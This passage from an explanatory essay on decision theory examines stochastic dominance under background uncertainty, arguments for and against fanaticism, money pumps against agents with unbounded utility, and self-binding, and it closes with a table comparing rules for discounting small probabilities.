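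The level therefore depends on how widely the background is spread. Suppose the probabilities fall off exponentially on both sides of the most likely total, shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every ρ lives. Then the share of shortfalls that are of one life or less is never more than 1 − e^(−1/ρ), or roughly 1/ρ. More generally, the rule requires the agent to choose a chance p of saving V lives over saving v lives for certain when

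p × (1 − e^(−V/ρ)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/ρ)

An expected utility maximiser whose utility for saving x lives was 1 − e^(−x/ρ), which has a limit of 1, would make the same comparison. Here are the results when the sure option saves one life and ρ is a million:

| Chance of success | Lives the long shot must save before the agent has to choose it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 900,000 | about 2.3 million |
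| 1 in 1.1 million | no number is enough |

For the first gamble, the rule almost matches the expected number of lives saved. For the last gamble, both options are permissible whenever the prize is large. If ρ were a thousand instead of a million, the level would be about 1 in 1,000.

The shape of the background matters too. On a bell curve, probabilities fall faster and faster away from the middle. If the target is low enough, nearly all the outcomes that fall short of it therefore miss by less than one life, so the long shot can't dominate. Tarsney therefore concentrates on backgrounds whose tails shrink no faster than exponentially. He proves that with such a background, an option with a higher expected value will dominate if the uncertainty is spread widely enough, but the spread has to be much greater when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He concludes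 that people are usually allowed to refuse Pascal's mugger, but are also allowed to pay him.

That freedom can lead to a loss over several choices. Suppose an agent has a sure $10 and may swap it for a tiny chance of a fortune, which it may then swap for a sure $9. If neither option in each swap dominates the other, the rule permits both swaps but requires neither, so the agent can end up $1 poorer. Tarsney notes that the standard axioms require a coherence across preferences that his rule doesn't.

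An agent can get that coherence by maximising expected utility with a limit on utility, as long as it applies its utilities to the total value of the world and always counts more value as better. It will then never choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney accepts that defenders of the standard axioms can add his results to their theory. Background uncertainty restricts how timid such an agent can be. With the background in the table, it would have to choose a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving one for certain, whatever its limit.

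### Should distant facts matter?

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses the same effect to argue for fanaticism. As Kosonen explains his argument, some background makes even an extremely unlikely prize stochastically dominate a sure good, if the prize is big enough. Suppose the agent could learn exactly how much value that background contains. If the long shot is better while the agent doesn't know, it seems that it must still be better on at least one possible answer, a principle called Negative Reflection. Another principle, Background Independence, holds that fixed facts about distant places or times never affect which of two options is better. So if the long shot is better on one answer, it is better on all of them, and even with no background at all. The same argument works for any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

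The intuitive objection behind Background Independence is that nobody should have to count the people in a distant galaxy, or find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, before deciding whom to help today. An agent with a limit on its utility might have to do this, as the example of humanity's past showed.

Under Tarsney's rule, an agent that has to take a long shot while it is uncertain about a distant galaxy may be free to refuse once a telescope resolves that uncertainty, whatever the telescope finds. Tarsney concedes that it seems implausible at first for background uncertainty to affect what rationality requires, but he defends the conclusion.

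However, Wilkinson's argument can't be sound, because two of its premises, stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, contradict its conclusion, fanaticism. Kosonen credits this point to Jeffrey Russell, who wrote *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Suppose one St Petersburg game pays in happy lives, and a second always pays one life more. The second game stochastically dominates the first, so it should be better. But whatever the second game pays out, a fanatic would then give up that prize to play the first. Negative Reflection therefore implies that the second game is not better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

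An agent must therefore give up at least one of the three principles, and which one it gives up affects whether it stays consistent over time. An agent that violates Negative Reflection may pay to avoid free information, like the agent choosing between the Risky and Safe boxes. An agent that gives up Background Independence may have to study distant galaxies before choosing, but it need not reverse its plans. Expected utility with a limit gives up Background Independence and keeps the other two principles.

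### Doing without the limit

An expected utility maximiser with no limit on its utility also satisfies Independence, so the $1 ticket doesn't work against it. But such an agent is fanatical, and a different money pump can exploit it.

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg game. Like Barrett's fanatic, she values the game at more than any prize it can pay. The owner of ticket B, for a separate game with the same prizes, plans to visit her, tell her what A has won, and offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. Whatever A has won, even $1 million, Lin will prefer B and accept. Before the visit, though, she considers B no better than A and doesn't want to spend $100 on the swap. So she pays $50 to cancel the meeting, although she could have kept A for free by meeting him and declining.

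Independence doesn't rule this out, because it covers mixtures of finitely many prospects and A has infinitely many possible prizes. Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinite lists with a principle called Countable Independence. If each prospect in one list is at least as good as its partner in another, and some are better, then mixing the first list gives a better prospect than mixing the second in the same proportions. Lin prefers B to A given any result of A, and A to B given any result of B, so the principle requires her to prefer each ticket to the other. She can't do that, so she violates it.

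The standard axioms rule Lin out in another way. Any chance of receiving ticket A, however small, has infinite expected value and so beats a sure $10, which violates Continuity. Kosonen notes that this is why the orthodox view puts a limit on utilities. Russell and Isaacs don't think rationality requires Continuity, so they rely on the pump instead. They say Continuity's main advantage is that it makes the mathematics easier.

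One reply is to give the game a more exact value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes a theory that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes Mark Colyvan's proposal, which compares two games state by state and adds up the differences, each weighted by its probability. If one game always pays $1 more than another, it is exactly $1 better under this method, whereas ordinary expected utility gives both an infinite value. Both methods are improvements, but neither stops the pump. If A has won $16, B is still infinitely better under either method, so Lin still wants to swap.

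### Binding oneself

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply differently, arguing that money pumps prove nothing when infinities are involved. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she does better to take any particular piece as well, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. If Eve can bind herself, she should commit to taking, say, the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, and her present choices don't influence her later ones, they think it is rational for her to take each piece. She is then expelled because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

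Arntzenius and colleagues treat bets with no upper limit in the same way. Suppose a stranger will toss a coin until it lands tails, and offers an endless list of bets on which toss that will be. The first wins $3 if tails comes up on toss 1. The second loses $4 if tails comes up on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes up on toss 2. The third loses $10 if it comes up on toss 2 and wins $21 if it comes up on toss 3, and so on. Each bet is favourable on average. The second, for instance, is worth ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = 25 cents. But anyone who takes them all loses $1 however the coin lands. They answer that the player should compare whole sets of bets. Any finite number of these bets is better than none, and there is no best set. They see no need to limit utility.

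Russell and Isaacs accept that an agent may have no good alternative when every plan is worse than some other plan. But Lin isn't in that position, because she has only three plans. Paying to cancel is worse than meeting the man and keeping her ticket, and no other plan is sure to do better than that.

The idea that Lin is rational but unable to control her later self doesn't depend on infinity, so it would equally excuse an agent that has a cutoff and pays a cent to lose its right to swap E. Anyone who uses money pumps against cutoffs therefore can't dismiss this money pump just because it involves infinitely many prizes.

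Lin has less to lose by binding herself, though, than an agent with a cutoff does. If she commits to keeping ticket A and it wins $16, she keeps the $16 and avoids paying $100 for a ticket that will probably win a few dollars. An agent with a cutoff risks ruin if it binds itself to play E.

Russell and Isaacs show that Countable Independence rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. This doesn't strictly require a numerical limit on utility. In their example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and she finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. With only three outcomes, no such series is possible, and her preferences satisfy the principle. But she would give up a sure trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. An agent can therefore be consistent without neglecting remote chances.

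The table compares these theories with the cutoff rules.

| Rule | Does it respect dominance? | Does it satisfy Independence? | Is it fanatical? | Can a dealer exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unlikely outcomes | Not always | No | No | Yes |
| Ignore unlikely states | Not always | No | No | Yes |
| Trim the tails | Yes, with a tie-breaker | No | Sometimes, if a vast prize is already fairly likely | Yes |
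| Cutoff that depends on the prize | Not always, and never if the cutoff rises with the prize | No | Only if the cutoff falls towards zero and utility has no limit | Yes |
| Cutoff that depends on the menu or setting | Not always | No | Only if the cutoff can fall towards zero | Yes, even if no probability changes |
| Cutoff for states that rises as their probabilities rise | Not always | No, but the agent keeps to its plans | No, unless a tie-breaker applies | No, but it may follow a plan to ruin |
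| Ignore what one knows won't happen | Yes, with a tie-breaker | No | Only where knowledge is impossible, perhaps including lotteries | Yes |
| Ignore what would be abnormal (Martin Smith) | Yes, with a tie-breaker | Only for mixtures made by coins, dice or lotteries | Yes, for bets on fair random processes | Yes, if evidence changes what is normal |
| Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty | Yes | Not required | Not required, unless the background is spread widely enough | Possibly, because it permits losing swaps |
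| Expected utility without a limit | Yes, though some infinite games need an extra rule | Yes, but not Countable Independence | Yes | Yes, with infinitely many possible prizes |
| Expected utility with a limit | Yes, except in states with probability zero | Yes, including Countable Independence | No | No |
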